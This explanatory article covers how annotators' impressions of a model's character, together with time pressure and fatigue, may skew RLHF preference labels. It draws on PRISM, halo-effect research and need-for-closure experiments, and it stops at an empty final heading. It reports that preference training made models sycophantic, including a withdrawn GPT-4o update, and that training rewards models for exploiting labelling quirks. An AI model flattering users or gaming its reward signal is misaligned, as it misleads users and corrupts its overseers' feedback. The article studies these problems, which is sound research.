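# How annotators' impressions of a model's character affect preference labels under workload

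## What preference labels record, and where character and workload come in

A preference label records which of two or more language model responses a person judged better, or the score they gave each one. Companies that build chat assistants collect these labels from paid annotators and from users, then train their models to produce more responses like the ones people preferred. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, suits goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as being helpful or finding the right tone for someone who is upset.

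An annotator is a person who gives preference labels, for pay or on request. An answer can sound warm or evasive, and after reading a few answers, an annotator may believe that the model itself is warm or evasive. This belief is an impression of the model's character, which is different from a judgment that one answer is correct. It can influence ratings of other qualities, such as accuracy, which psychologists call a halo effect. Annotators also sometimes work quickly or for hours, with several texts on the screen at once. If these demands make annotators rely more on their impressions, the labels change, and the model trained on them may change too.

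### From the annotator's screen to the trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's request. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which gives any response a score. Finally, they optimise the language model against those scores.

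The book also gives two answers to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One bluntly tells the user to practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other calls the panic normal, suggests a single practice run, and tells the user to pick the one or two points that the audience should remember. The answers differ in both tone and advice. An annotator who picks the warmer one may have preferred its advice, preferred its tone, or already come to trust a model that talks this way. Whatever the reason, the dataset records the same prompt, chosen response and rejected response.

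Developers often discard even the strength of the preference. Lambert notes that Anthropic's early annotators marked their preferences on an eight-point scale, but that the reward model still trained only on which response they preferred. The preferred response may also be incorrect, since annotators have to choose one even when both are wrong.

To build the reward model, developers typically take a language model, swap the layer that predicts words for one that outputs a single number, and adjust it until the numbers fit the labels. The usual link between numbers and labels is the Bradley-Terry model:

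$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and the difference between them is the reward gap. With a gap of 0, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance, because 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73, and a gap of 2 raises the chance to 88%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same 73% as scores of −2 and −3. Training raises the probability that the formula assigns to the annotators' choices, without using their reasons. If annotators pick warm answers more often, whatever the cause, training raises the score given to features of warm writing.

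The language model in training, known as the policy, then writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers commonly subtract a KL penalty from the score, which grows as the policy moves away from the model it started from. This penalty can be weak. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) multiplied it by 0.001, and the team thought it might not have been needed at all. Some developers instead use direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the labels by applying the same logistic rule to the policy's own probabilities.

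Preference labels are noisy even when annotators aren't tired. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which had people choose among four texts at a time, the researchers agreed with one another in about 60% of cases. They agreed with the hired annotators in 38% of cases on a sentiment task and 46% on summaries, where guessing would give 25%. Random disagreement of this kind mostly makes a reward model less precise. A bias that many annotators share is a bigger problem because it skews thousands of labels in the same direction. The paper also warned that training gives a model an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process.

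### Ways of collecting labels

Annotators usually compare responses, and in the strictest version they cannot see which model wrote which response. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four models names such as "Model A", reassigned the names for each conversation topic, and shuffled the models' positions on the screen. An annotator who disliked Model A on one topic could not recognise it by name on the next. Hiding the names keeps a brand's reputation from influencing the labels, but annotators still see each model's writing style, and a distinctive style may be enough to identify the model.

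*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes how OpenAI had annotators rank four to nine responses to each prompt to speed up collection. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs, all from one person on one occasion. The pairs were so correlated that the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled them into the dataset as separate observations. This matters when auditing a dataset, because one passing impression can affect 36 rows.

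With numerical ratings, annotators score each response on a scale of 1 to 5 or on a slider. Ratings keep information that comparisons lose, such as whether two equally rated responses both scored 90 or both scored 20. One can derive rankings from ratings, but not the reverse. However, rating is harder for annotators, and the scores are less comparable between people.

Feedback from ordinary users contains less information. A user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on one response, usually with no other response to compare it with. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained on heart emojis that users attached to responses, and listed other possible signals, such as whether the user comes back the next day. Meta has tried several of these signals in its social chat products. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes models that predict whether a user will give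 a thumbs up or will continue the conversation within ten minutes. The team found such data noisy even after heavy filtering and kept trained annotators' comparisons as the main reward. These signals probably have another problem besides noise. A user's decision to keep talking or to return the next day may well reflect what they think of the model, so it is hard to treat as a judgment of one response.

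Paid annotators face the same difficulty when they judge conversations. Nie and colleagues used two set-ups. In static annotation, an annotator reads a finished conversation and judges only the last response or responses. In interactive annotation, the annotator talks to the chatbot and judges its responses after every turn, so they have already dealt with the chatbot themselves before each judgement. Lambert reports a related worry, which he credits to the researcher John Schulman, that perhaps the person who wrote the prompt should not label the answers, because they may reward answers that agree with them.

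### PRISM, a dataset in which annotators stay with one model

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a public dataset that combines several of these forms. The researchers recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Each annotator was asked to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about personal values and two on something controversial. The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a response good and so didn't tell annotators to ignore a model's manner, which means their impressions of it could affect their labels.

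The annotator starts each conversation by writing a prompt. Up to four models answer it, and the annotator rates each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software records the position as a number from 1 to 100 but hides it from the annotator, so that earlier scores don't anchor later ones. The model with the highest rating continues the conversation, with ties broken at random. At each later turn, the annotator rates two responses from that model, which differ only because of random sampling. Conversations averaged 3.4 turns. Scores within a later turn were closer together than scores in the opening turn.

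PRISM labels from the first and fourth turns are both slider positions, but they are different kinds of evidence. In the first turn, the annotator compares unfamiliar models. By the fourth, the annotator has already picked one model over up to three others and has read several more of its answers.

An annotator's impression of a model's character can be response-level or model-level. A response-level impression comes from the text on the screen, as when an answer sounds arrogant. A model-level impression builds up over many answers, and the annotator brings it to the next answer before reading it. PRISM has some direct evidence about response-level cues. When Kirk and colleagues regressed ratings on features of the text, phrases in which a model disclaims having opinions because it is an AI lowered the score, though less than outright refusals did. All the features together explained only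 6% of the variation in scores, so content, taste, and impressions that can't be measured by counting words could explain much of the rest.

Model-level impressions are harder to see, partly because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores. Suppose an annotator has grown fond of a model and rates everything it writes ten points higher. In a later PRISM turn, both responses come from that model, so the raw ratings rise but a comparison between them does not show the fondness. The effect cancels exactly only if it raises both responses equally. An annotator who reads a vague sentence charitably because of which model wrote it will help the vaguer response more. The choice of format still matters, because much of a model-level impression is hidden in comparisons within one model but not in comparisons between recognisable models.

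*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a reanalysis of PRISM, comes closest to measuring the two levels side by side. It tested whether the qualities annotators said they valued, such as factuality or creativity, predicted their first-turn ratings. They did when each quality was measured for the model as a whole, by averaging other annotators' perceptions of it, but not when it was measured in each response with a text-based proxy. This suggests that models have manners which different people perceive in similar ways, and an individual annotator could not form a stable impression without something of the sort. The result could also mean that people respond to what a model is like as a whole, but it does not require that reading, because the model profiles average over many people, which removes noise, and the annotator giving the rating never saw them.

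PRISM also asked annotators to rate the winning first answer on fluency, factuality, safety and other qualities. Chen and colleagues note that annotators gave these ratings after the conversation had ended. A factuality score for the first answer may therefore partly reflect the annotator's later impression of the model, and the data provide no way to remove this influence.

### Three kinds of workload

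Workload means the demands of the labelling job, and it covers three conditions that people often confuse. Time pressure is having too little time to read each item properly. A countdown on the screen creates it, and a quota or pay per label can too. Fatigue builds up over long work, and an annotator can be tired even with plenty of time for the current item. Cognitive load is attention taken up by other tasks at the same moment, and it can be high even in the first minute of a shift.

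Annotators in PRISM-X had a heavy cognitive load but little obvious time pressure. They carried on four conversations at once in a four-panel window, but the researchers set a minimum of two minutes per topic and encouraged them to speak to each model enough to form an opinion. The original PRISM task took 70 minutes on average, and the researchers told the models to keep answers to 50 words, partly to limit fatigue. Annotators gave 68,371 ratings, about 46 each. Lambert observes that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models. A single task of about an hour, like PRISM's, is a poor guide to the state of someone who labels all week.

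*On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, by Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, reviews survey research for people who collect labels. Respondents satisfice, meaning that they settle for a quick and easy answer instead of a considered one, and some "straightline", choosing the same option whatever the question. Fatigue can severely alter answers late in a long task. If the items come in a fixed order, tired annotators always label the same ones. These findings mostly concern questionnaires, so they make a shift in preference labels plausible without showing one. They also do not show that tired annotators rely on the model's character in particular, rather than choosing the longer answer or the one on the left.

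### From workload to the policy

The effect at issue is a chain with four links:

1. Workload changes how much an annotator's impression of the model's character counts in a judgement.
2. The changed judgements produce different preference labels.
3. A reward model trained on those labels gives different scores.
4. The policy, trained to score highly, behaves differently.

The strongest evidence concerns how labels affect the trained model. In the PRISM-X experiment, Kirk and colleagues trained models on the PRISM ratings, which made them more sycophantic (flattering or over-agreeing with the user), more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, and wordier. Annotators preferred the trained models to the original. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company withdrew within days because the model had become sycophantic.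 The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, which OpenAI thought had probably amplified the shift, but this evidence is weaker because the update included several other changes. Nobody in either case varied the workload of the people who gave the feedback or recorded their impressions of the model's character.

Much less is known about how workload affects labels. In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues knew of no study that had measured fatigue or quantified response biases in this kind of labelling. Lambert's September 2026 edition still lists how repetitive labelling shifts an annotator's preferences as an open question. Researchers have mostly studied the links separately, with different people doing different tasks, and no known experiment has traced the effect of a change in workload through to a trained policy.

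## Deciding whether a model's character should count in the label

A label collector has to decide whether a model's character should influence the label before asking whether tired annotators rely on it more. An annotator who prefers the more tactful answer is labeling correctly if character is meant to count, and introducing an error if it isn't. The dataset contains the same row in both cases, so we have to know what the collector wanted before we can call a preference for warm answers a bias.

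### Character as a goal and as a source of error

The user who was panicking about a presentation shows why a collector might want character to count. That user probably has to calm down before any advice will be useful, so a kind tone is part of the help. Tone and advice are also hard to separate here, since telling an anxious person to practise only once is both tactful and a recommendation. People reasonably want candour from an assistant too, because a model that admits it doesn't know something lets the user look elsewhere. If the labels ignore tact and candour, the model will still have a manner, but annotators won't have chosen it.

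The opposing worry is that annotators mistake a confident manner for competence. Suppose a user asks what a £60 coat will cost after a 15% discount. One response confidently states that it will cost £45. The other says, correctly, that it is probably £51 and suggests checking at the till. An annotator who is swayed by confidence will pick the wrong answer, and training will then raise the score of a false statement. A policy can also probably learn to sound sure more easily than it can learn to be right.

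These positions conflict less than they seem to. Someone can value tact for its own sake and still object when an annotator treats a confident tone as evidence of accuracy. A data collector can therefore count character as a separate quality while trying to keep it from affecting any other judgement.

The choice changes the instructions. A collector who wants character to count might write:

> Choose the response you would rather this user received. Consider whether it is correct, handles the user's situation tactfully, and is open about any uncertainty.

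A collector who wants a judgement of accuracy alone might write:

> Check each factual claim and choose the response whose claims are more accurate. Do not reward warmth, politeness or confidence, or penalize hesitation. If the claims are equally accurate, mark a tie.

Annotators should pick the £51 response under either instruction. Under the broader one, they could fairly count its hesitation as a small fault, because the arithmetic is too simple to justify it. They would still have to work out the price, since they can't tell whether confidence is justified until they know the answer. Under the accuracy instruction, many annotators would mark the two answers about the presentation as a tie, because they contain advice and almost no facts, and the dataset would not show which one to prefer.

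### The halo effect

An instruction to ignore manner only works if people can follow it. The psychologist Edward Thorndike (1920) found reason to doubt that they can when he examined the ratings army officers gave their subordinates for physique, intelligence, leadership and character. The officers were told to judge each quality independently, but he found the correlations between their ratings "too high and too even". For three of the officers, ratings of physique had an average correlation of 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

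*Procedures in employment psychology*, an early handbook, reports Thorndike's figures for a single judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.58 with those of leadership, 0.51 with physique and 0.64 with character. Even flying, a specialised skill, had an average correlation of 0.67 with general ability as an officer. Thorndike concluded that a general opinion of each man had influenced the ratings of his separate qualities, and called this a halo.

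Nisbett and Wilson (1977) pointed out in *The Halo Effect* that correlations like these can't prove that a halo exists. People with pleasant personalities may really be better looking on average. Raters may also have standards that happen to go together. A football player might like hearty men and admire a muscular build, while a drama student might like witty men and admire a lean build. If hearty men tend to be muscular and witty men tend to be lean, both raters' scores for personality and looks will be correlated, even if neither judgement influences the other.

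For an experiment, Nisbett and Wilson filmed two interviews with the same psychology instructor, a French-speaking Belgian with a noticeable accent in English. In the warm interview, he said that class discussion stimulated him and that students seemed to enjoy his paper assignments. In the cold one, he said that he allowed little discussion and set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. Each of 118 University of Michigan students watched one interview, which lasted about seven minutes. They rated how much they would like him as a teacher, then how appealing or irritating they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

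On an eight-point scale, the warm group rated their liking for him at 5.48 on average, and the cold group rated theirs at 3.18. Most of the warm group found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, and most of the cold group found them irritating. The warm group split about evenly over his accent, while an overwhelming majority of the cold group disliked it.

He might have smiled more in the warm interview. To check, the researchers showed the videos without sound to another 34 students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost identically in both. The difference in the main experiment must therefore have come from the sound. The silent videos couldn't show whether he had softened his accent while playing the friendlier role.

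Most students denied that their liking for him had affected the other ratings. Those who saw the cold interview tended to believe the reverse, that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Some grew heated when the researchers pressed them on it. If annotators are similarly unaware of what influences their ratings, they could sincerely report that they ignored a model's manner when they hadn't.

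The halo effect has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, people use a general impression to guess at something they don't know, as when an annotator trusts a careful-sounding model on a medical claim they can't check. In the strong form, the impression changes how people judge something even when they have enough information to judge it independently, as it did with the instructor's appearance. Reference material and more time should help an annotator who is guessing, but may do less for one who has already read the evidence and still thinks the likeable answer is more accurate.

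All of this evidence comes from psychology studies in which people judged a person. Whether an accent is appealing is also a matter of taste, and the halo effect might influence judgements of fact less. Nisbett and Wilson describe an earlier study by Landy and Sigall that is somewhat closer to labelling, because its participants judged a text. Male students rated an essay higher when they believed an attractive woman had written it, especially when the essay was poor.

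A model's reputation alone may affect how annotators judge it. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, people who had heard that a lecturer was warm judged him a more effective teacher than people who had heard that he was cold. This finding supports hiding models' names from annotators. But warmth may well help someone teach, just as it may help an assistant calm a worried user, so it is hard to draw the line between a halo effect and a fair judgment.

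### Inferring hidden qualities from visible cues

Annotators often can't observe accuracy directly and have to infer it from the text. Psychologists describe this inference with the lens model, which Chen and colleagues trace to Kenneth Hammond's work in the 1950s. In the model, a judge estimates a hidden quality, such as whether an answer is factual, from visible cues, such as its length, its tone or the number of figures in it. The judge makes errors when the weight they give a cue doesn't match how the cue actually relates to the quality. For example, an annotator who trusts confident answers will do fairly well if confident answers are correct more often, and badly otherwise.

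Researchers can estimate the weights by collecting many judgements and checking which cues go with high ratings. Chen and colleagues did this for 29,347 first-turn responses in PRISM. In simplified notation, their equation was:

$$\text{rating} = C + w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_{12} f_{12} + M + P + e$$

C covers everything the responses in one conversation share, including the prompt and the annotator's habit of scoring high or low. Each f is a measured feature of the text, and each w is that feature's weight. M stands for the model that wrote the response, P for the response's position on the screen, and e for whatever remains.

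Length had the largest weight of the twelve features. When a response was longer by one standard deviation, a typical difference between answers to the same prompt, its rating was 5.56 points higher on the 100-point scale. The same increase in relevance to the prompt corresponded to 3.69 points, and in lists and headings to 1.93. Annotators also perceived longer answers as more factual. Names and numbers, a rough sign of factual content, were almost unrelated to how factual an answer seemed to them.

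The PRISM question was whether a response was "factual and informative", and a longer answer often does contain more information, so the effect of length may not be a halo. Chen and colleagues had no independent check of the facts, so they could estimate how much weight annotators gave to length but not how much it deserved.

Their equation also can't separate annotators' general liking for a model from the model's real quality, because M absorbs both. The model's identity and the position on the screen explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations, and adding all twelve text features raised this to 25.6%. Annotators clearly rated some models higher than others for reasons that these features don't capture, but those reasons could be better answers, a more likeable manner, or both.

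Chen and colleagues averaged PRISM annotators' separate ratings of each of 21 models on seven qualities, including factuality, creativity and safety. The average correlation between these qualities was 0.92, so a model that scored well on one usually scored well on all of them. The halo effect that Thorndike described would produce this result, but so would real differences between the models, if the better ones write better, know more and make fewer mistakes.

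The researchers then removed the effect of each model's general standing. Annotators who cared more about a particular quality still gave higher ratings to models that other people thought especially strong in it. The average coefficient was 0.29 with a standard error of 0.08, where zero would mean that the separate qualities added nothing. The association disappeared when the researchers deliberately mismatched the qualities, for example by pairing annotators' concern for one with models' scores on another. The seven ratings therefore reflected more than a single overall opinion, but how much a general impression influenced each one remains unknown.

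### Confident answers and judged accuracy

To measure a halo effect on accuracy judgments, researchers need to vary an answer's tone and count its actual errors. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) did both. The researchers had several models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with a hidden instruction that set the tone. One version asked the model to sound cautious and unfamiliar with the topic, and another, authoritative and persuasive. One group of crowdworkers scored each response overall from 1 to 5, another marked whether it contained particular types of error, and a third rated its assertiveness. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each error type themselves to estimate the true error rates.

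The crowdworkers missed factual errors whatever the tone, but they missed more in assertive answers. Compared with the researchers' count, they underestimated the factual error rate by about 5 percentage points for cautious answers, 16 for ordinary ones and 22 for assertive ones. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers thought cautious answers contained more. In lens model terms, they relied on hesitation as a cue to error when it was associated with fewer errors.

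This study is more direct evidence about preference labelling than research on a Belgian instructor, because people were judging model responses, but it is less well controlled. A model told to sound authoritative may change what it says as well as how it says it. Comparing the crowdworkers' ratings with the researchers' accounts for differences in the number of errors between conditions, but errors in assertive answers may have been harder to spot. The researchers acknowledged that their own ratings were not strictly unbiased. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and the main comparison excludes those refusals.

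Hosking and colleagues also looked for an effect on trained models. Assertiveness ratings correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, though better answers might simply sound more assertive. At a given quality score, answers from Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, were more assertive than those from Cohere's Command 52B. The researchers treated this as preliminary evidence that such training raises assertiveness more than quality. This evidence is weak because the two models differed in size, maker and training data, and Command had also learned from preference scores. The models date from 2023, so the gaps may be different in current ones. The experiment shows that tone can affect judgements of accuracy, but the researchers did not vary the annotators' workload, so it does not show when the effect grows.

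### Similar helpfulness ratings for different characters

Changing a model's character does not always change its overall rating. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna respond to 2,991 Reddit posts by people venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times, first without a persona, then as a close friend of the writer and then as the writer's therapist. Two other language models scored the answers for soothing (comforting the writer), reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the writer's view of what had happened and who was to blame).

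Both personas were more soothing than the version without one. The friend endorsed the writer's view more and reframed it less, while the therapist did the opposite. The researchers then showed 94 American adults without clinical expertise one post each, with its three answers in random order. On a scale from 0 to 4, helpfulness averaged 2.87 for the friend, 2.78 for the therapist and 2.73 for the version without a persona. The estimated gap between friend and therapist was 0.10 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.27, and the researchers had decided in advance to treat answers less than half a point apart as equivalent.

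This is compatible with the result about assertiveness, because Hosking and colleagues contrasted opposite tones and asked about facts, whereas Chi and colleagues contrasted two supportive personas and asked for a general opinion. It also doesn't rule out a halo effect on how readers judged the content. The friend and the therapist both sounded caring, which could have raised both scores equally. A reader might also have liked the friend's manner but preferred the therapist's advice, leaving the totals about the same. Each reader saw answers to only one post and so had little chance to form an impression of a persona over several answers.

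The scores were similar despite a difference that a collector might care about. The researchers asked the same readers to identify each behaviour. Two clinically trained annotators had both found an endorsement in 30 cases, and the readers, by majority vote, caught 18 of them (60%). The readers recognised the personas correctly 48% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing, so they noticed a difference in character but often missed what the model was agreeing with.

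Endorsement can be the right response, as when someone whose employer has cheated them may need to hear that their complaint is fair. But a data collector who wants to reward justified agreement and discourage flattery can't do so from helpfulness scores alone. Separate ratings would help only if annotators could recognise endorsement reliably, and even the two trained annotators agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.40 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

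### One overall preference or separate ratings

Annotators who give a single overall preference weigh the model's character together with the response's other qualities. This helps with character because the right amount of tact depends on the user and the situation, and an annotator can judge that more easily than the people collecting the data can specify it beforehand. But the preference doesn't show how much weight the annotator gave to character.

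Overall scores can also give factual accuracy less weight than a collector would like. In an earlier experiment for the same paper, Hosking and colleagues compared overall scores with the errors that other annotators had marked in the same responses. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misstatements of information in the prompt lowered it much less. Factual errors take annotators more work to find than refusals do.

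Separate ratings of character and content let the collector decide how much each should matter. For example, the collector could use tact only to choose between equally accurate responses. An auditor can also see when a popular response scored well for manner and badly for facts. But annotators may not judge the two independently, even when the form asks about them separately.

Hosking and colleagues gave annotators some responses that a model had written for a different prompt. These responses were irrelevant to the prompt on the screen, but there was no reason to expect their facts to be worse. Annotators still marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, although the instructions said to judge factuality regardless of the request. The researchers suspected that annotators decided a response was bad and then expected to find errors in it. Some annotators may have understood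 "factually incorrect" to mean the wrong answer to the question, but that would not explain why they also saw more self-contradiction. Different people gave the overall scores, but dividing the questions between groups did not solve the problem, because each annotator can still form a general impression from the response itself.

Some simple algebra shows what this does to a combined score. Let A be the accuracy score that an annotator would give if manner had no influence, and T the score for manner. Suppose that the halo adds a fraction h of T to the accuracy score, and that the collector gives accuracy a weight of w_A and manner a weight of w_T. The combined score is then:

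$$w_A(A + hT) + w_T T = w_A A + (w_T + h\,w_A)T$$

Suppose the collector weights accuracy at 0.7 and manner at 0.3, and each point of manner adds h = 0.2 points to the accuracy score. Manner then has a total weight of 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.44. If the collector drops the manner score, manner still has a weight of 0.14. These numbers are illustrative, but whenever h is above zero, character still affects the final score after the question about it is excluded. To estimate h, a collector could write the same facts in two tones and ask different annotators to rate the accuracy of each version. Any consistent difference between the ratings would come from tone.

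A stronger safeguard is to check a response's facts without showing the checker its tone. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, describe mistaking fluent writing for truthful writing as a halo effect, and recommend splitting a response into single claims for fact-checking. A checker who sees only "the coat costs £45" isn't exposed to the confident tone of the full response. The recommendation comes from a position paper and rests on research in psychology, so it is not a tested remedy for preference labels. Somebody also still has to read the whole response, because it can leave out the most important claim even if every claim it makes is true.

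Asking annotators to explain their choices is a poorer substitute. In PRISM, annotators rated how much each quality had mattered when they chose their favourite response. Chen and colleagues found that these ratings correlated strongly with how well annotators thought the response did on the same quality, but hardly at all with measurable features such as length. An annotator who chose a response for its factuality may sincerely have found it factual, but the explanation wouldn't show whether the response's length had caused that belief.

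Annotators who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, but how annotators prioritized broad qualities didn't predict this weight. A collector who wants to know about a response's manner may therefore learn more from a concrete question, such as whether it sounded surer than its evidence allowed, than from asking whether it was honest.

For most general assistants, it would be sensible to have one group check the claims and another give an overall preference in which tact and candour explicitly count. The second group's choices will still reflect any halo effect, but the collector can compare them with the fact checks to see where annotators preferred pleasant responses that contained errors. Elangovan and colleagues suggest first having experts independently apply the instructions to a sample of items. If the experts disagree about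 what counts as candour, the instructions need revision before anyone can blame the annotators.

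## Why time pressure and fatigue can make impressions count for more

If a confident tone can make annotators miss factual errors, it may make them miss more when they are busy. Two older lines of research in social psychology suggest why. According to the first, busy people form impressions as usual but lack the attention to correct them. According to the second, hurried or tired people want to reach a judgment quickly, so they keep their first impression. In most of the experiments behind both ideas, students judged other people. None tested annotators, so they offer only a possible mechanism for preference labelling.

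### Correcting a first inference takes effort

Gilbert, Pelham and Krull (1988), in *On Cognitive Busyness*, divided how people judge someone into three steps. An observer first categorises what someone is doing (she is fidgeting), then infers a trait (she is an anxious person), and finally corrects the inference for the circumstances (a stranger is asking about her secrets, and most people would fidget). They argued that the first two steps happen almost automatically. Correction takes deliberate effort, so it should suffer first when attention runs short.

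In one experiment, 47 female students watched seven silent clips, each about 20 seconds long, of a young woman talking to a stranger. She looked anxious in five of them. All the students saw the same footage, but the subtitles naming each conversation's topic differed. Half the students read that the anxious clips were about things like public humiliation and sexual fantasies, while the other half read that every topic was harmless, such as world travel or great books. Someone who looks anxious while discussing great books is probably an anxious person, whereas discussing sexual fantasies with a stranger could make even a calm person look anxious.

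Half the students in each group also had to memorise the topics in order. This kept them busy with the information they needed for the correction, and they remembered it better than the others, scoring 11.79 out of 14 on a recall test against 10.30. All the students then rated how anxious the woman was in daily life on 13-point scales. Those with no extra task gave her 10.31 when the topics were harmless and 7.79 when they were embarrassing, a gap of 2.52 points. Among the students who were memorising, the gap was only 0.40, so they made less use of the topics even though they remembered them better.

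In a second experiment, students heard a man read a speech for or against legal abortion, knowing that the experimenter had assigned his side at random. They then estimated his real opinion, again on a 13-point scale. Estimates for the two sides differed by 3.3 points among students who only had to listen, and by 6.4 points among students who expected to write and deliver their own speech afterwards. The second group remembered his assigned side just as well and felt just as certain of their estimates.

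This second experiment is closer to labelling, because the students were judging words. An annotator who has to think of the next message while reading the model's reply is in a similar position to a student with a speech to prepare. The circumstances an annotator should correct for are usually in the prompt. If a user asks for a one-word answer, a curt reply reveals little about the model. A busy annotator could remember that request and still think the model is curt.

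However, Gilbert and colleagues measured what students believed about a person and did not test whether that belief affected their judgement of anything else. For labels to change, annotators must also let their opinion of the model affect their judgement of the answer. This is plausible, since setting that opinion aside presumably takes effort too.

A very heavy load might instead make impressions count for less. Gilbert and colleagues thought that inferring a trait from someone's words takes more attention than inferring it from their face or gestures, and would be the next step to fail. Since a text model has only words, an overloaded annotator might miss its tone and go by something cruder, such as length. The researchers also suggested that people can learn to correct their impressions automatically in familiar settings, which would give experienced annotators some protection.

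### Wanting a settled answer

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski offers an explanation based on motivation. His book *The Psychology of Closed Mindedness* (2004) defines the need for closure as a desire for a firm answer to a question, whatever that answer is. Deadlines raise this need because they make an early answer useful. Noise, dull tasks and tiredness raise it because they make further thinking unpleasant. Having to give a judgement also raises it, as annotators must when the form doesn't allow a tie. Fear of making a serious mistake lowers it, and so does an interesting task.

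*Motivated closing of the mind* (Kruglanski and Webster, 1996) describes two resulting tendencies. People feel some urgency to reach an answer, so they seize on early information. They also want the answer to last, so they freeze on it and give later information less weight. Together these tendencies should strengthen the primacy effect, in which the same information counts for more when people meet it early than when they meet it late.

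This account predicts that a hurried annotator will judge a model's later answers too generously if its first answer was charming and too harshly if it was curt. It doesn't predict a bias towards warm models in particular.

The need for closure may also change what people look for. Kruglanski describes an experiment in which participants had to find out whether someone was an architect. Those with a high need for closure tended to ask about typical features of architects, such as creativity, which a painter might share. Those who wanted to avoid closure preferred questions that would distinguish architects from painters, such as whether the person was good at mathematics. An annotator who has decided that a model is careful might similarly look for caveats and citations, which a careless model can also produce, instead of checking whether the citations support the claims.

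People who consider fewer alternatives also have less reason to doubt themselves. Kruglanski reports that participants were more confident in their judgements under time pressure, in noise and on dull tasks, but Gilbert's busy students were only as confident as everyone else. In either case, asking annotators how sure they are would be a poor way to find the labels that workload has affected.

### Experiments on hurried and tired judges

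Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, ran three experiments with 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers. They varied the time pressure on participants and how much participants feared having their judgement evaluated. One experiment tested for a primacy effect in impressions of a person, another for ethnic stereotyping, and the third for anchoring, in which an estimate stays too close to its starting point. In the impression experiment, time pressure strengthened the primacy effect, and making participants accountable for their judgements weakened it.

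In the anchoring experiment, participants compared the probabilities of simple events with those of compound ones. People tend to start from the probability of one part and adjust too little. For example, if three independent steps each succeed 80% of the time, all three succeed only 51% of the time, but someone who starts from 80% will probably guess too high. Time pressure made such errors larger and accountability made them smaller. Early information can therefore have too much influence even when people aren't judging a person, which makes it more plausible that the same happens when they judge text.

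Freund, Kruglanski and Schpitzajzen (1985), in *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*, tested the primacy effect in three more experiments. They again varied time pressure in one. In the other two, they asked some participants for a global judgement of a person and others for judgements on several dimensions. The effect was stronger under time pressure and when participants gave a global judgement. It was weaker when participants feared evaluation or when a mistake could harm the person they were judging.

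The result about global judgements is relevant to whether annotators should give one overall preference or separate ratings. Separate ratings don't stop a halo effect, but having to give several might keep annotators from settling on an early impression. Whoever collects the labels could also tell annotators how a wrong label might harm a user. Both ideas are extrapolated from findings about how people judge other people.

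*On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired* (Webster, Richter and Kruglanski, 1996) found that students who had just sat a long final exam showed a stronger primacy effect than students who weren't tired. The difference disappeared when the researchers held students accountable for their impressions. However, an exam is a different strain from hours of labelling, and students leaving one may be stressed or impatient as well as tired.

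The effect of accountability gives some evidence about why tired students relied on early information. If the exam had used up their ability to think carefully, a reason to be careful should not have helped much. Accountability could have helped if the exam had instead made careful thinking feel like too much effort, by making that effort seem worthwhile. Webster and colleagues connect their findings to the second explanation but also discuss the first. The experiment doesn't rule out the first, because tired students may have had less capacity but used more of what remained when they were held accountable.

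Accountability may help less against time pressure than against fatigue. Kruglanski and Freund predicted that time pressure would make a bigger difference to people who feared evaluation, whereas in the later study fatigue made no difference to people who were accountable. One possible reason is that tired people can make an extra effort, but nobody can read a long answer properly in ten seconds. Telling annotators that someone will audit their labels might therefore help when they are tired but do little when their quota is too high.

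### Effect sizes and replications

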